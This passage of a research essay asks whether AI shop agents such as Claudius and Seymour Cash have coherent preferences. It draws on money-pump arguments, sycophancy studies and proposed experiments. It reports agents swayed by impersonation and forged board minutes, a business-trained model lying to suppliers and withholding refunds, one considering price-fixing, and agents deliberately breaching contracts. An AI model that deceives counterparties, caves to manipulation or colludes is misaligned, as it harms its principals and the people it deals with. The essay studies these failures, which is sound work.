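| 3 | $2,500 in credit | $125,000 in credit |
| 4 | $125,000 in credit | $6,250,000 in credit |

Ben went through the cycle only once, but he needed no money to start. Because he paid after receiving the credit, he could have bought any amount and kept 98% of it for free.

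The shop never lost $49,000 in cash. Credit costs a shop money only when customers exchange it for goods, and the agent cancelled the happy hour's orders after someone questioned whether the shop could afford the promotion. Ben's credit was one of those orders, number 46, so it was presumably cancelled too.

### What the credit loop proves

The loop proves that the agent's prices contradicted each other, but not, by itself, that its preferences did. The agent was willing to owe $50 of goods in return for $1, and it treated a $1 reduction in its debt as equal to $1 in cash. Together, these imply that it would owe $49 more in return for nothing. That is incoherent only if the agent would have refused to give $49 of credit to a customer who simply asked for it. No customer asked, and these agents handed out gifts so freely that it might well have agreed.

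The agent may not have been weighing the deals at all. It praised the sale of credit in much the same terms whether the shop received a dollar or two cents for each dollar of credit, and even an agent with very unusual preferences should care about a fifty-fold difference in price. It got the multiplication right, so the problem wasn't arithmetic. More likely, it misjudged what kind of deal this was. Ben had described his purchase as up-front capital for the business, and the agent called it an investment. Shops like gift cards because selling credit brings in money early, but it does so only when the customer pays with money.

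The agent's beliefs were less coherent than its preferences. In an urgent message to Andon Labs, it put the cost of the goods it had promised at about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It also listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash and warned that the shop might go bankrupt without it. But the agent had let Ben pay in credit. Either it believed both that the $1,000 was cash and that it was credit, or it had forgotten about the credit when it wrote the message.

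Another, less damning explanation is that the agent consistently wanted to please people. A customer had asked it to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. Mark got 9 out of 10 on both and Ben got 10 out of 10. Andon Labs thought the agent cared far more about these scores than about profit, and the agent's urgent message did list the customers' high ratings before the half a million dollars of costs. An agent that wanted high scores would have made all of these deals even without circular preferences.

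But then the agent cancelled the orders, writing that Craig, whom it called a trusted advisor, had warned it about the shop's finances. A tendency to agree with whoever is talking explains both the deals and the cancellation. This habit is steady, but it doesn't give the shop a consistent ranking of outcomes, because the agent judges the same promotion brilliant or a mistake depending on whether Ben or Craig is talking.

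### Sorting the losses by cause

Most of the other famous losses have a more ordinary explanation than incoherent preferences.

| Loss | Main cause | Evidence of incoherence? |
|---|---|---|
| MacBooks promised for $5 to someone with a copied staff profile | False belief about who was asking | Very little |
| Free stock after forged board minutes | False belief, which the agents had at first avoided | Some |
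| Metal cubes sold below cost | Missing information about costs | None |
| Discount codes abolished, then restored | Reversal | Fairly strong |
| PlayStation refused "under any conditions", then bought | Reversal | Fairly strong |
| Manager's approval of most lenient requests | Weakness shared by both agents | Little |
| Broken bike sold for $38 when a stronger agent got $65 | Less bargaining skill | None |
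| $50,000 of credit for nothing | Misjudged deal | Strong for beliefs, weak for preferences |

A false belief is a good excuse for a loss only if the agent couldn't easily have checked it. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage a person's money and accounts. Another model, posing as someone with a plausible reason to ask, tried to talk each agent into transferring money or revealing private information. In the easier tasks, the agent could check the story with people who would truthfully deny it. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Every model checked less than a third of the claims it could have checked.

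An agent that cares about its principal's money should make a free phone call before sending thousands of dollars to a stranger. Not calling is careless, but a careless agent can still have a consistent ranking of outcomes and act on it badly.

The agents' acceptance of the forged minutes is harder to excuse, because they first recognised the minutes as a probable fraud and later accepted them without any reported new evidence. This seems more like failing to retain a correct belief than an ordinary mistake.

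The reversals are the best evidence in the table against stable preferences. The agent refused to buy a PlayStation "under any conditions", then bought one after a colleague suggested that it would be good marketing, although a PlayStation was no more useful to a snack machine than before. The agent could have changed its goal, but nothing outside the conversations gave it a reason to. The main doubt is whether the first refusal expressed a preference or was only the kind of firm sentence that a model tends to write when a few people make an odd request.

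The manager's instructions put profit first, yet it refused only about one in nine of the shopkeeper's repeated requests for exceptions. It would have refused more if the two agents had really had different goals. Both ran on the same model, so the conflict seems to have been more between their instructions and what they had learned in training than between the agents themselves.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that scatter

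There are two serious ways to interpret the losses that remain. One is that these agents don't persistently pursue any goal. The other is that they do, and the goal is customers' approval. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same when the model tries the task again, as it would if the model were steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no pattern. (This is not the same as incoherent preferences. An agent that went round the same money pump every time would score 0.)

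Suppose a customer asks for a discount that the agent should refuse, and the agent grants it with probability p. With squared errors, the total error is p, the bias part is p² and the variance part is p − p². The error-incoherence, which is the variance part divided by the total error, is therefore 1 − p. An agent that gives in nine times out of ten scores 0.1, and one that gives in one time out of a hundred scores 0.99.

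By this measure, the shops provide examples of both kinds. If every request for leniency that Seymour Cash, the manager, received had deserved refusal, its 89% approval rate would mean an error-incoherence of only 0.11. Freysa, the game in which a model gave away its prize money on the 482nd attempt, would score almost 1. These are only illustrations, because the requests weren't identical and some of Seymour's approvals were probably justified. But they suggest that "the agent wants to please" describes Seymour better than it describes Freysa.

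### The case against any lasting goal

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4, which ran the happy hour. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and compared the attempts with more reasoning than usual to those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their mistakes varied more. A shopkeeper agent may take thousands of actions, so this gives reason to doubt that it will stick to one aim. But the tests used exam questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and nobody was pushing the model towards a particular mistake.

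Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a single ranking behind models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between two jokes, two people in a moral dilemma, two cities by population or two isotopes by half-life. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the options in both orders.

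Suppose a model has one ranking and sometimes deviates from it at random. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The models often broke this rule. When asked who should be sacrificed, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, random deviations from a single ranking couldn't account for the pattern of choices.

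Several consistent rankings often explained the choices better than a single ranking did, as if the model picked one of them before each answer. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A customer who keeps asking such an agent for a discount may eventually get an answer based on a ranking that favours generosity. If each request independently had a 2% chance of this, 140 requests would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

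This is probably the best scientific support for the view that a model has no single goal. But all seven models were fairly small, though one, GPT-OSS 20B, has also run an office shop for Andon Labs. Some of the models seemed to have one ranking for a task. Another, OLMo 3 7B, apparently had almost five rankings of cities by population, even though that question has a correct answer. So several rankings can reflect confusion about the facts as well as competing values. The method also combines separate calls, and can't rule out that some models have circular preferences within a single call.

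Language models hold contradictory beliefs even when nobody tries to mislead them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave two neighbouring ranges chances of 40% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined range a chance of 81.67%. A bettor could use this to guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B and almost 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the contradictions ten times as large.

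*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that several models behaved like textbook rational agents in response to the economic content of a choice, but that irrelevant features of the menu could still affect what they chose.

Nearly all the recorded losses favoured the customer, but this is weaker evidence of a steady wish to please than it seems, because random mistakes would produce the same record. Suppose a metal cube costs the shop $60 and the agent quotes $40 half the time and $80 the other half. The average quote equals the cost, but customers buy only at $40, so the shop loses $20 on every cube it sells. The $80 quotes are missing from the record because nobody posts screenshots of them.

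### The case for customer approval

Other evidence supports the rival view. Andon Labs saw sycophancy in agents running on all six of the models it had used. Nearly all the agents' deception took the form of inventing things to satisfy the person asking, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. In its account of Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic suspected that training models to be helpful had led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Such a friend has understandable preferences, though not the ones a shop owner would choose.

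This view explains the happy hour, the discounts and most of Seymour's approvals with a single idea. It explains the missed Irn-Bru sale poorly, because that sale would have pleased both the customer and the owner. Its defenders could reply that Claudius wanted to sound agreeable rather than get people what they wanted, and that promising to keep the request in mind sounded agreeable. That reply is plausible, but it changes Claudius's supposed goal from satisfying customers to having pleasant conversations.

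Wanting to please may be more than one goal. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that sycophancy comes in three kinds: a desire for harmony, triggered by warmth and group pressure; a desire for approval, triggered by flattery; and a desire to avoid conflict, triggered by the risk of an argument. If these hypotheses are right, a shop agent that avoids conflict might give in to an angry customer and hold firm with a charming one, while an agent that seeks approval might do the opposite.

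The behaviour of newer models makes it unlikely that every agent has a fixed wish to please. In simulated games described by TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 was told to maximise its bank balance and paid almost no refunds. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts for services such as catering and then decided whether to honour them. The agents retaliated in at least 89.5% of the games in which a partner broke the contract. They also broke contracts with cooperative partners, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning suggested that about 94% of breaches by the customer agents were deliberate.

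Instructions can also change the behaviour a great deal. When He and colleagues added safety instructions, the share of attacks on GPT-5.4 that succeeded in the Chinese tasks fell from 18.1% to 0.6%. But in the real shops, some agents gave discounts despite explicit orders not to. Since instructions suppress the wish to please in some cases and not in others, it is better described as a tendency than as an aim.

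What an agent gives away also matters. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests whether agents stay loyal to their principals, treats revealing a secret and giving in on price as separate failures, because an agent can keep every secret and still give in on price. An agent that wanted the counterparty's approval above all should reveal secrets as well as give in on price.

The evidence suggests that the agents of 2025 had a strong and fairly reliable tendency to agree with whoever they were dealing with, so their losses weren't just noise. But agreeing with each person in turn doesn't amount to a lasting goal for the shop. The whole system of model, instructions, notes and tools therefore probably lacked coherent preferences about prices and stock, although none of the recorded losses is a proven money pump.

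### Deceived people and experienced traders

People lose money to tricksters too, and we don't usually conclude that the victims have no goals. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, put the 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3 billion. In a typical case, a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier by email and gets an employee to send a payment. The copied Slack profile behind the $5 MacBooks was a variation on this, although most employees would have objected to such a low price.

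*The psychology of scams* (2009), a study of mass-marketed scams by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, found that people who are especially vulnerable to them aren't generally poor decision-makers, and may have successful careers. Victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, and reported putting more effort into analysing the offer than non-victims did. Some seemed to half-recognise the scam and avoided telling their families, as if to avoid having their suspicions confirmed. They were a little like the two agents that identified the board minutes as a forgery, discussed them at length and then obeyed them.

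The study also found that people who had responded to a scam before were more likely to be interested in another. Since a sizeable minority of humans behave this way, repeated losses don't prove that a victim lacks human-like preferences.

Still, scammers usually tempt people with a large prize or frighten them, whereas Claudius gave away a tungsten cube to colleagues who offered it nothing. The study lists the desire to be liked among the needs that scams exploit, but a human shopkeeper with that weakness would probably also worry about losing the shop.

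Market experience can remove some human inconsistencies. People often demand much more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. In 2003 the economist John List reported that among people who traded sports cards, this gap was smallest for those with the most trading experience. The reason may have been that people without the gap were more likely to become traders. List tested this in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011) by giving people market experience, and found that experience alone could remove the gap.

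Other inconsistencies are more persistent. Many people choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $80 but put a higher price on the second bet, a contradiction called preference reversal. If you prefer the first bet but value it at $8 and the second at $12, a trader can sell you the second for $12, swap it for the first, and buy that back for $8, leaving you with no bet and $4 less than you started with.

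*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment in which Chu and Chu ran a money pump on people, using real money. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new bets. But in Loomes and colleagues' experiment, people traded in repeated markets without being pumped. The gap between their buying and selling prices shrank, while preference reversals persisted.

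Loomes and colleagues suspect that people resist con tricks less through consistent preferences than through simple rules, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door. If so, a human shopkeeper who refuses to sell a car for $1 hasn't shown coherent preferences either, and may only have a good rule about offers that are too good to be true.

Experience helped these people because they remembered it. A shopkeeper agent learns from a bad trade in this way only if a record of the trade reaches a later model call. AI buyers also don't always look for the right warning signs. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents bought services from experts who, like car mechanics, knew better than their customers what work was needed. Fraud by the experts was widespread, even over repeated rounds, because the buyers seemed to judge offers mostly by price. The agents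 were also generally worse at establishing cooperation than people in earlier experiments.

### An experiment that could decide

The shops' recorded losses can't settle whether the agents are incoherent, but researchers could test this without spending much by offering an agent closed cycles of trades. They would need to specify its goal carefully, because deliberately trading in a circle can be coherent. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was told to reach $20,000 in revenue and that nothing else counted. It proposed that it and a rival roaster buy 30 kilograms of coffee from each other at $1,000 a kilogram, which would have given each of them $30,000 in revenue and left both with as much coffee as before. When GPT-6 Astra controlled both roasters, they made a trade of this kind in every run. These circular trades were coherent because they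 served the agents' revenue target.

In the proposed experiment, the agent would therefore be told that more cash is better and that sales volume doesn't count. It would hold one crate of drinks and could swap it for another. The crates would differ in profit margin, popularity and shelf life, so that more than one ranking of them would be reasonable.

1. Ask the agent to compare three crates in pairs, first within a single call and then in separate calls. Repeat this at least 30 times, shuffling the order of the options.
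2. Offer swaps for $1 each that lead back to the first crate. In other runs, offer the same swaps in the opposite direction.
3. Hold memory fixed by making each offer in a fresh call that contains only the instructions, the current crate and the cash balance.
4. Vary the memory. Give some agents a full record of their trades, some only their own notes, and some a full record buried in unrelated messages.
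5. Vary what the customer wants. The offer comes from a neutral catalogue, from a friendly customer who hopes for a yes, or from an equally friendly one who hopes for a no.

The opposite direction matters because an agent with circular preferences will pay to go round only one way. An agent that says yes to everyone will go round both ways. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Fresh call for each offer | Full record of trades | Customer hopes for a no |
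|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent ranking | Refuses at least one swap in each direction | Same | Same |
| Circular preferences | Completes the cycle in one direction only | May notice the loop and stop | Little change |
| Wish to please | Completes the cycle in both directions | Mostly the same | Refuses |
| Several rankings | Completes the cycle sometimes | Completes it less often if it sticks to earlier choices | Little change |
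| No real preference, fee overlooked | Can complete the cycle in both directions | Stops once it notices the falling balance | Little change |

An agent that switches at random between the three rankings of cola, lemonade and iced tea described earlier would make each choice in the circle two times out of three. It would accept all three swaps in one direction with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and in the other with probability (1/3)³, or about 4%. An agent with truly circular preferences should accept all three close to 100% of the time in the first direction and close to 0% in the second. Thirty runs in each direction would be enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

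Recent models know about money pumps and often suspect a test, so the researchers could hide the cycle among ordinary trades and use five crates instead of three. But Gustafsson's argument requires the agent to know every offer in advance, so they should also run a version that discloses the whole sequence. That version should use his order of offers, in which looking ahead doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences. If the agent paid in both versions, it would be much harder to blame the loss on missing information.

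After the first cycle, the researchers could offer the agent new crates to see whether it had learned anything, and offer human volunteers the same trades. Chu and Chu's results suggest that most people would soon stop paying. If an agent with a full record of its losses kept paying, comparing it to a deceived human would be much less convincing.

The researchers could test the happy-hour deal separately. They would give one copy of the agent Ben's offer, scaled down to $50 of credit for $1, payable out of the credit. A customer would ask another copy for $49 of credit as a gift. If the agent usually gave the gift, it was generous, and Ben could have just asked for the credit. If it usually refused the gift but accepted Ben's offer, even when shown the final balance, its choices would contradict each other.

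## Whether the repairs made the agents more coherent

Anthropic's shop could have stopped losing money without Claudius becoming more coherent. A program that rejects every sale below cost would stop the losses even if a shop's agent kept trying to give the stock away. The agent's preferences would be the same as before, and the giveaways would return as soon as someone switched the program off.

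A better test is whether a repair also affects choices it wasn't designed to change. An agent that has come to value the shop's money more consistently should become stricter about discounts, refunds, store credit and gifts. If the repair only blocks one kind of loss, the agent should stay just as generous in other ways.

### What each repair changes

| What changes | Examples | Effect on the agent's choices |
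|---|---|---|
| Information | Showing the purchase cost of each item | More consistent where the agent didn't know the cost |
| Permitted actions | Prepayment, spending limits, human approval, identity checks | Mostly the same, but some no longer take effect |
| Procedure | Required research before each quote | More consistent quotes |
| Who decides | A manager agent | Depends on how consistently the manager refuses |
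| The model's dispositions | Firmer instructions, different training | Could change any of them |

Claudius sold metal cubes below cost without having found out what they cost, so its aim may have been perfectly consistent. Displaying the cost gives every model call the same figure, so the agent's beliefs about costs vary less from one conversation to the next. This is a real but narrow gain in coherence. Displaying the cost also makes later losses more informative, because if an agent can see that a hat cost $20 and still sells it for $10, ignorance of the cost can't explain the loss.

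Prepayment and spending limits don't affect the agent's judgement. The $80 limit in the newsroom test ruled out another PlayStation, but by itself it wouldn't have stopped Claudius from buying seven $75 games and giving them away.

Human approval adds a person's preferences to the system. The shop as a whole then refuses to sell a MacBook for $5, but only after its agent has agreed to the sale, so it now looks less consistent to the customer. This can be expensive if a court holds the firm to the agent's promise, as a tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had promised.

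An identity check limits what a stranger can get the agent to do, but it also corrects the agent's false belief about who they are, so it can make the agent's choices fit its aims better. But it wouldn't have helped with most of Claudius's discounts, which customers got just by asking.

Requiring agents to research prices before quoting them is probably the best candidate for a repair that improved coherence. Previously, an agent could invent different prices for two people who asked for the same product on different days. Afterwards, it based both quotes on what suppliers charged. But the requirement covers only quotes, so an agent can still research a price carefully and then waive it.

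Only instructions and training can prepare an agent for situations nobody foresaw. Instructions are the weaker of the two, since some of Andon Labs' office agents gave discounts that their instructions explicitly ruled out.

### Random traders in an orderly market

The economist Shyam Sunder discovered by accident that a simple rule can achieve a lot without help from the traders who follow it. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), he recalls a course on computer trading he taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s.

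His students traded an imaginary good over a computer network, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller knew only their own costs, for example $34 for the first unit and $46 for the second. Each buyer knew only what each unit was worth to them. Anyone could name a price at any time, and a trade happened when a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the students' prices quickly settled in the low $80s.

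Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode then replaced the students with 12 copies of a program whose strategy was one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200. A buyer bid a random price between zero and what the unit was worth to it. The programs didn't remember, learn or try to make a profit. Their only rule was never to propose a price that would lose them money.

Gode and Sunder published the results in 1993 and called the programs zero-intelligence traders. They also tested a version without the rule, which picked any price from 1 to 200. To compare the markets, they used a measure called allocative efficiency:

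allocative efficiency = gains from trade achieved ÷ gains from trade possible

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, summarises the results across five patterns of supply and demand:

| Traders | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Human students | Close to 99% |
| Random, barred from trading at a loss | Close to 99% |
| Random, without the rule | About 90% or less |

The result surprised Gode and Sunder so much that they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many, but none changed the result.

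Suppose, for example, that a unit is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a seller $60. If they trade, they gain $40 between them, whatever the price. A random bid between $0 and $100 is at least as high as a random asking price between $60 and $200 only about 6% of the time. But if they make new random offers each round, they have a more than 99% chance of trading within 100 rounds. The rule prevents harmful trades, and repeated attempts make most of the useful ones happen.

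These traders are not coherent. A buyer might pass up a unit at $30 because it happened to bid $15, then bid $90 a moment later and pay $80. If the buyer prefers to keep its money, no ranking of its options fits both choices. Yet the market as a whole looks as if sensible people were trading in it.

A shop could get a similar benefit from a program that rejects sales below cost. Anthropic's account of the second phase describes no such program. Claudius could see an item's cost, but it still had to decide whether to sell below it.

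The rule would also do less for a shop than the 99% suggests, because allocative efficiency counts both sides' gains together, while a shop owner cares about the shop's own share. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes Gode and Sunder's finding that individual traders' profits strayed further from theoretical predictions among the random traders than among the humans.

Suppose a can of cola costs the shop $1 and the agent quotes random prices between $1 and $3. The average quote is $2, for a profit of $1. A customer who asks nine times and takes the lowest quote will pay about $1.20 on average, which cuts the shop's profit by 80%. Someone looking only for sales below cost would miss this, because the shop never sells at a loss.

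The rule also has to cover every way of giving something away. Ladley mentions later work by Bosch-Domènech and Sunder in which efficiency fell once traders could trade in several linked markets. A shop that sells snacks, issues store credit and pays refunds is also running several linked markets. A minimum price for snacks wouldn't have stopped the "happy hour" agent from giving away $50,000 of credit.

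### A manager with a real veto

Another way to protect an agent with unreliable preferences is to require someone else's consent. In *Why Subagents?*, a post about groups that choose by unanimous agreement, the AI researcher John Wentworth explained why this can work.

In his example, one member of a two-person committee cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. They change their pizza only if neither objects. They will go from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both. But they won't swap one topping for the other, so they keep whichever they already have. The committee's ranking of pizzas is therefore incomplete, with the kind of gap that Thornley described.

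The committee is still safe from money pumps. A pump would leave it with its original pizza and less money, which is worse for any member who likes money. But that member has to approve every trade, and never approves one that makes things worse by its own ranking. A series of approved trades therefore can't leave it worse off, so it would block at least one trade in the pump.

By the same reasoning, a shop is immune to money pumps if one member has a consistent preference for money and can veto every trade, even if everyone else's preferences are circular. A manager agent alone could therefore give a shop this immunity.

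Seymour Cash didn't do this for Claudius. It approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. If it had approved each step of a three-trade pump at that rate, the whole pump would have got through about 70% of the time:

(8/9)³ ≈ 0.70

A good manager approves most requests if most are reasonable, so a high approval rate isn't a fault in itself. The problem was that Seymour reversed its refusals, both when Claudius pleaded for a customer and when it passed on forged board minutes. Wentworth's argument depends on having a member whose ranking stays the same while others make their case.

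A simple program with a fixed price floor meets this condition better than a second copy of a persuadable model. It might also help to show the manager only the cost, the price and the customer's record, without Claudius's plea, but nobody has reported trying that with Seymour.

Vetoes can leave a committee stuck. Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are, and explained why with a co-author in *Why Not Subagents?* Suppose John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, a pair that starts with mushroom keeps it, even though both prefer pepperoni.

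They can do better by making a deal before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David gives up his on the second. If one swap is likely to come up more often, they can make that concession apply only with some probability, so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which suits them both. Their joint choices now fit one ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. The post concludes that committees have a reason to turn themselves into a single coherent agent, but that the deal may fall through if the members expect different offers.

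Claudius and Seymour also came to agree, but not through a deal that benefited both. Seymour, which was supposed to protect the profit margin, conceded exceptions to Claudius, and Backlund doesn't mention anything it got in return. Two agents that merge their preferences this way may become more consistent with each other but worse at running a shop.

### Discounts that came back as refunds

After Seymour arrived, discounts and free items fell, while refunds and store credits rose. We would expect this if the repair had blocked two kinds of generosity without changing the agents' underlying tendency to be generous.

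The published figures don't settle whether the shop gave away less in total. Write D, F, R and C for the monthly value of discounts, free items, refunds and credits before Seymour arrived. If the values changed in the same proportions as the numbers Anthropic reported, then:

total before = D + F + R + C

total after = 0.2D + 0.5F + 3R + 2C

The total value of the shop's giveaways fell only if the 80% cut in discounts and the 50% cut in free items saved more than the tripling of refunds and the doubling of credits added. In an invented example, a shop starts by giving away $100 in discounts, $60 in free items, $40 in refunds and $30 in credits, for a total of $230. After the changes, it gives away $20, $30, $120 and $60, which is also $230, so it saves nothing overall despite the 80% drop in discounts.

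Displacement may explain the increase in refunds, but so could the shop's growth and the new payment links. Anthropic could check by looking at who received the refunds. They were ordinary business if they mostly went to people whose goods never arrived. But if customers who had just been refused a discount tended to get a refund or a credit instead, the agents had replaced discounts with other concessions.

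Even clear displacement wouldn't prove that the agents were incoherent, because an agent that consistently valued pleasing customers would also switch to refunds when discounts were restricted. But it would be evidence that the manager hadn't made the shop's agent care more about profit, since a refund usually costs more than a discount on the same item.

Customers also look for other ways to exploit a shop, as Anthropic's staff did once they tired of asking for discounts. A shop that repairs each weakness after someone has used it may therefore keep taking new losses, even if every repair works.

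### What the training changed

Training is the repair most likely to change an agent's preferences, and two Claude models allow an unplanned comparison. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 business training that it did not give Opus 4.8, and this training seems to have made Opus 4.7 both harder to scam and more dishonest.

The training may have pushed the model towards caring only about profit. An agent with that single aim would refuse a fraudulent supplier's offer, lie to an honest supplier when lying was profitable, and withhold customers' refunds, and Opus 4.7 did all three. The bargaining experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues gives some support to this explanation, because a small model became less honest when they trained it only to make money.

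The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* that an AI needs practice with adversaries to develop a robust and integrated mind, and that fixing one fault at a time tends to create others. On this view, Anthropic removed a useful skill along with the dishonesty because the model had learned them together.

But one can occur without the other. GPT-5.5 dealt honestly with suppliers and customers and still beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. It could have been just as coherent, since "make money without lying" is as consistent an aim as "make money". The small model also complicates the link, because training it for profit made it slightly more credulous as a buyer.

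Claude Fable 5 fits the single-aim reading worst, because it ruled out price-fixing as unethical but later considered proposing a price agreement. An agent that cared only about profit would have had no reason to object on ethical grounds, or to look for a respectable name for the agreement afterwards. Andon Labs suspects that models learn to misbehave when training rewards it but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they find excuses. If that's right, training left Fable 5 with two conflicting tendencies.

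Even the best traders earn far less than they could. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra's average of $15,515 is about a quarter of that. Low earnings can reflect a lack of skill or a lack of purpose, so the gap doesn't rule out that an agent has a single aim, but it is a reason not to infer one from a high place on the leaderboard.

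The business training probably changed habits such as doubting suppliers, bluffing and holding on to money, without giving the model one consistent goal. Offering closed loops of trades to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would test this. If the training made Opus 4.7 more coherent, it should refuse more often than Opus 4.8 to complete a loop, even when no scammer is involved.

### Do losses push agents towards coherence?

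In a March 2008 lecture, long before any AI ran a shop, Omohundro argued that economic life pushes agents to become more rational, because other agents can make money by finding and exploiting weaknesses such as circular preferences (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

Omohundro thought this pressure applied only to weaknesses that someone was already exploiting. He expected advanced AI to go further by examining and rewriting itself to remove every weakness before anyone found it. Claudius couldn't rewrite itself. Its developers made the repairs, mostly after seeing losses, so the shops have faced only the weaker pressure that comes from actual exploitation.

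In a 2021 essay, Katja Grace lists three ways incoherence could lead to change: the agent may reform itself, its makers may improve it, or more coherent competitors may beat it. She expects the result to resemble the original agent with less internal conflict. An agent unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. By the same reasoning, a shop agent that gives one customer 40% off and the next nothing might settle on 10% for everyone. But Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she points out that humans are still inconsistent.

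A year later, Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) questioned whether such repairs have to lead to coherence. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it has been inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still go in a circle.

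The example also shows that a repair can save money without removing the problem. Suppose the agent pays $1 whenever it swaps a fruit for one it prefers, and swaps fruits of equal value for free. A trader can lead it from apples to pears, oranges, bananas and back to apples. Before the repair, the agent pays for three of the four swaps. Afterwards it pays for only two, because it now values oranges and pears equally. Its loss per round falls from $3 to $2, but the trader can still repeat the round as often as they like.

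Grace also thinks that many useful systems will never need to become coherent. A machine could tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without looking for new ways to tidy it or trying to improve itself. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents. Much of Claudius's improvement came from rules like these, such as researching a price before quoting it.

Owners may even prefer an agent that doesn't pursue a goal single-mindedly. If they can't specify exactly what they want, an agent that relentlessly pursues the goal as they stated it will do things they hate. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. Anthropic's decision to drop the business training for Opus 4.8 is an example of this incentive.

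*AI prediction case study 5*, a reply to Omohundro, adds that an agent can be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but few lose money to the same trick repeatedly. An agent that loses only small amounts may have little reason to change. Pressure to change should be strongest where competitors are actively looking for weaknesses. Many of the office shops' customers were looking for weaknesses, but the shops' sales were small, and Andon Labs could gain more from a funny loss, as research or publicity, than it had spent on the snacks.

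In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections to the wider case for danger from advanced AI, or that the objections disappear if one changes the argument slightly. The shops can show what developers do when an agent keeps losing money, but they can't settle this dispute.

So far, the record of Project Vend fits Grace's later argument better, because each repair addressed a known problem and some may have moved the losses elsewhere. Omohundro's supporters could reply that these are early days, and that enough local repairs might eventually cover every weakness that matters. The two views make different predictions about later agents:

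| Test | If losses make agents more coherent | If repairs stay local |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that nobody has tried before | The agent resists it about as well as familiar ones | It often works until someone adds a repair |
| Switching off a price floor or a manager | The agent mostly keeps refusing bad deals | The old losses return |
| The cost of pleasing one customer | A similar limit for discounts, refunds and credit | Strict limits only where a rule applies |
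| A closed loop of trades | Newer agents refuse without needing a record | Agents refuse only when a record or rule stops them |

Results for the newest models are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected collusion but lied to suppliers, which looks like a repair to one kind of behaviour. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, which would fit a more consistent set of aims. But neither result comes from a test in which someone removed the safeguards or tried to lead the agent through a cycle of trades.

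Human approval will make it harder to tell whether the repairs made the agents more coherent. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that a co-founder of Andon Labs thinks even the most advanced models can't be trusted to run real businesses without supervision. If a person stops every bad deal, a shop's accounts will look the same whether its agent has learned to refuse a $5 laptop sale or still agrees to it. Shops could tell the difference by recording what the agent agreed to before anyone stepped in, and counting the deals a person had to stop.
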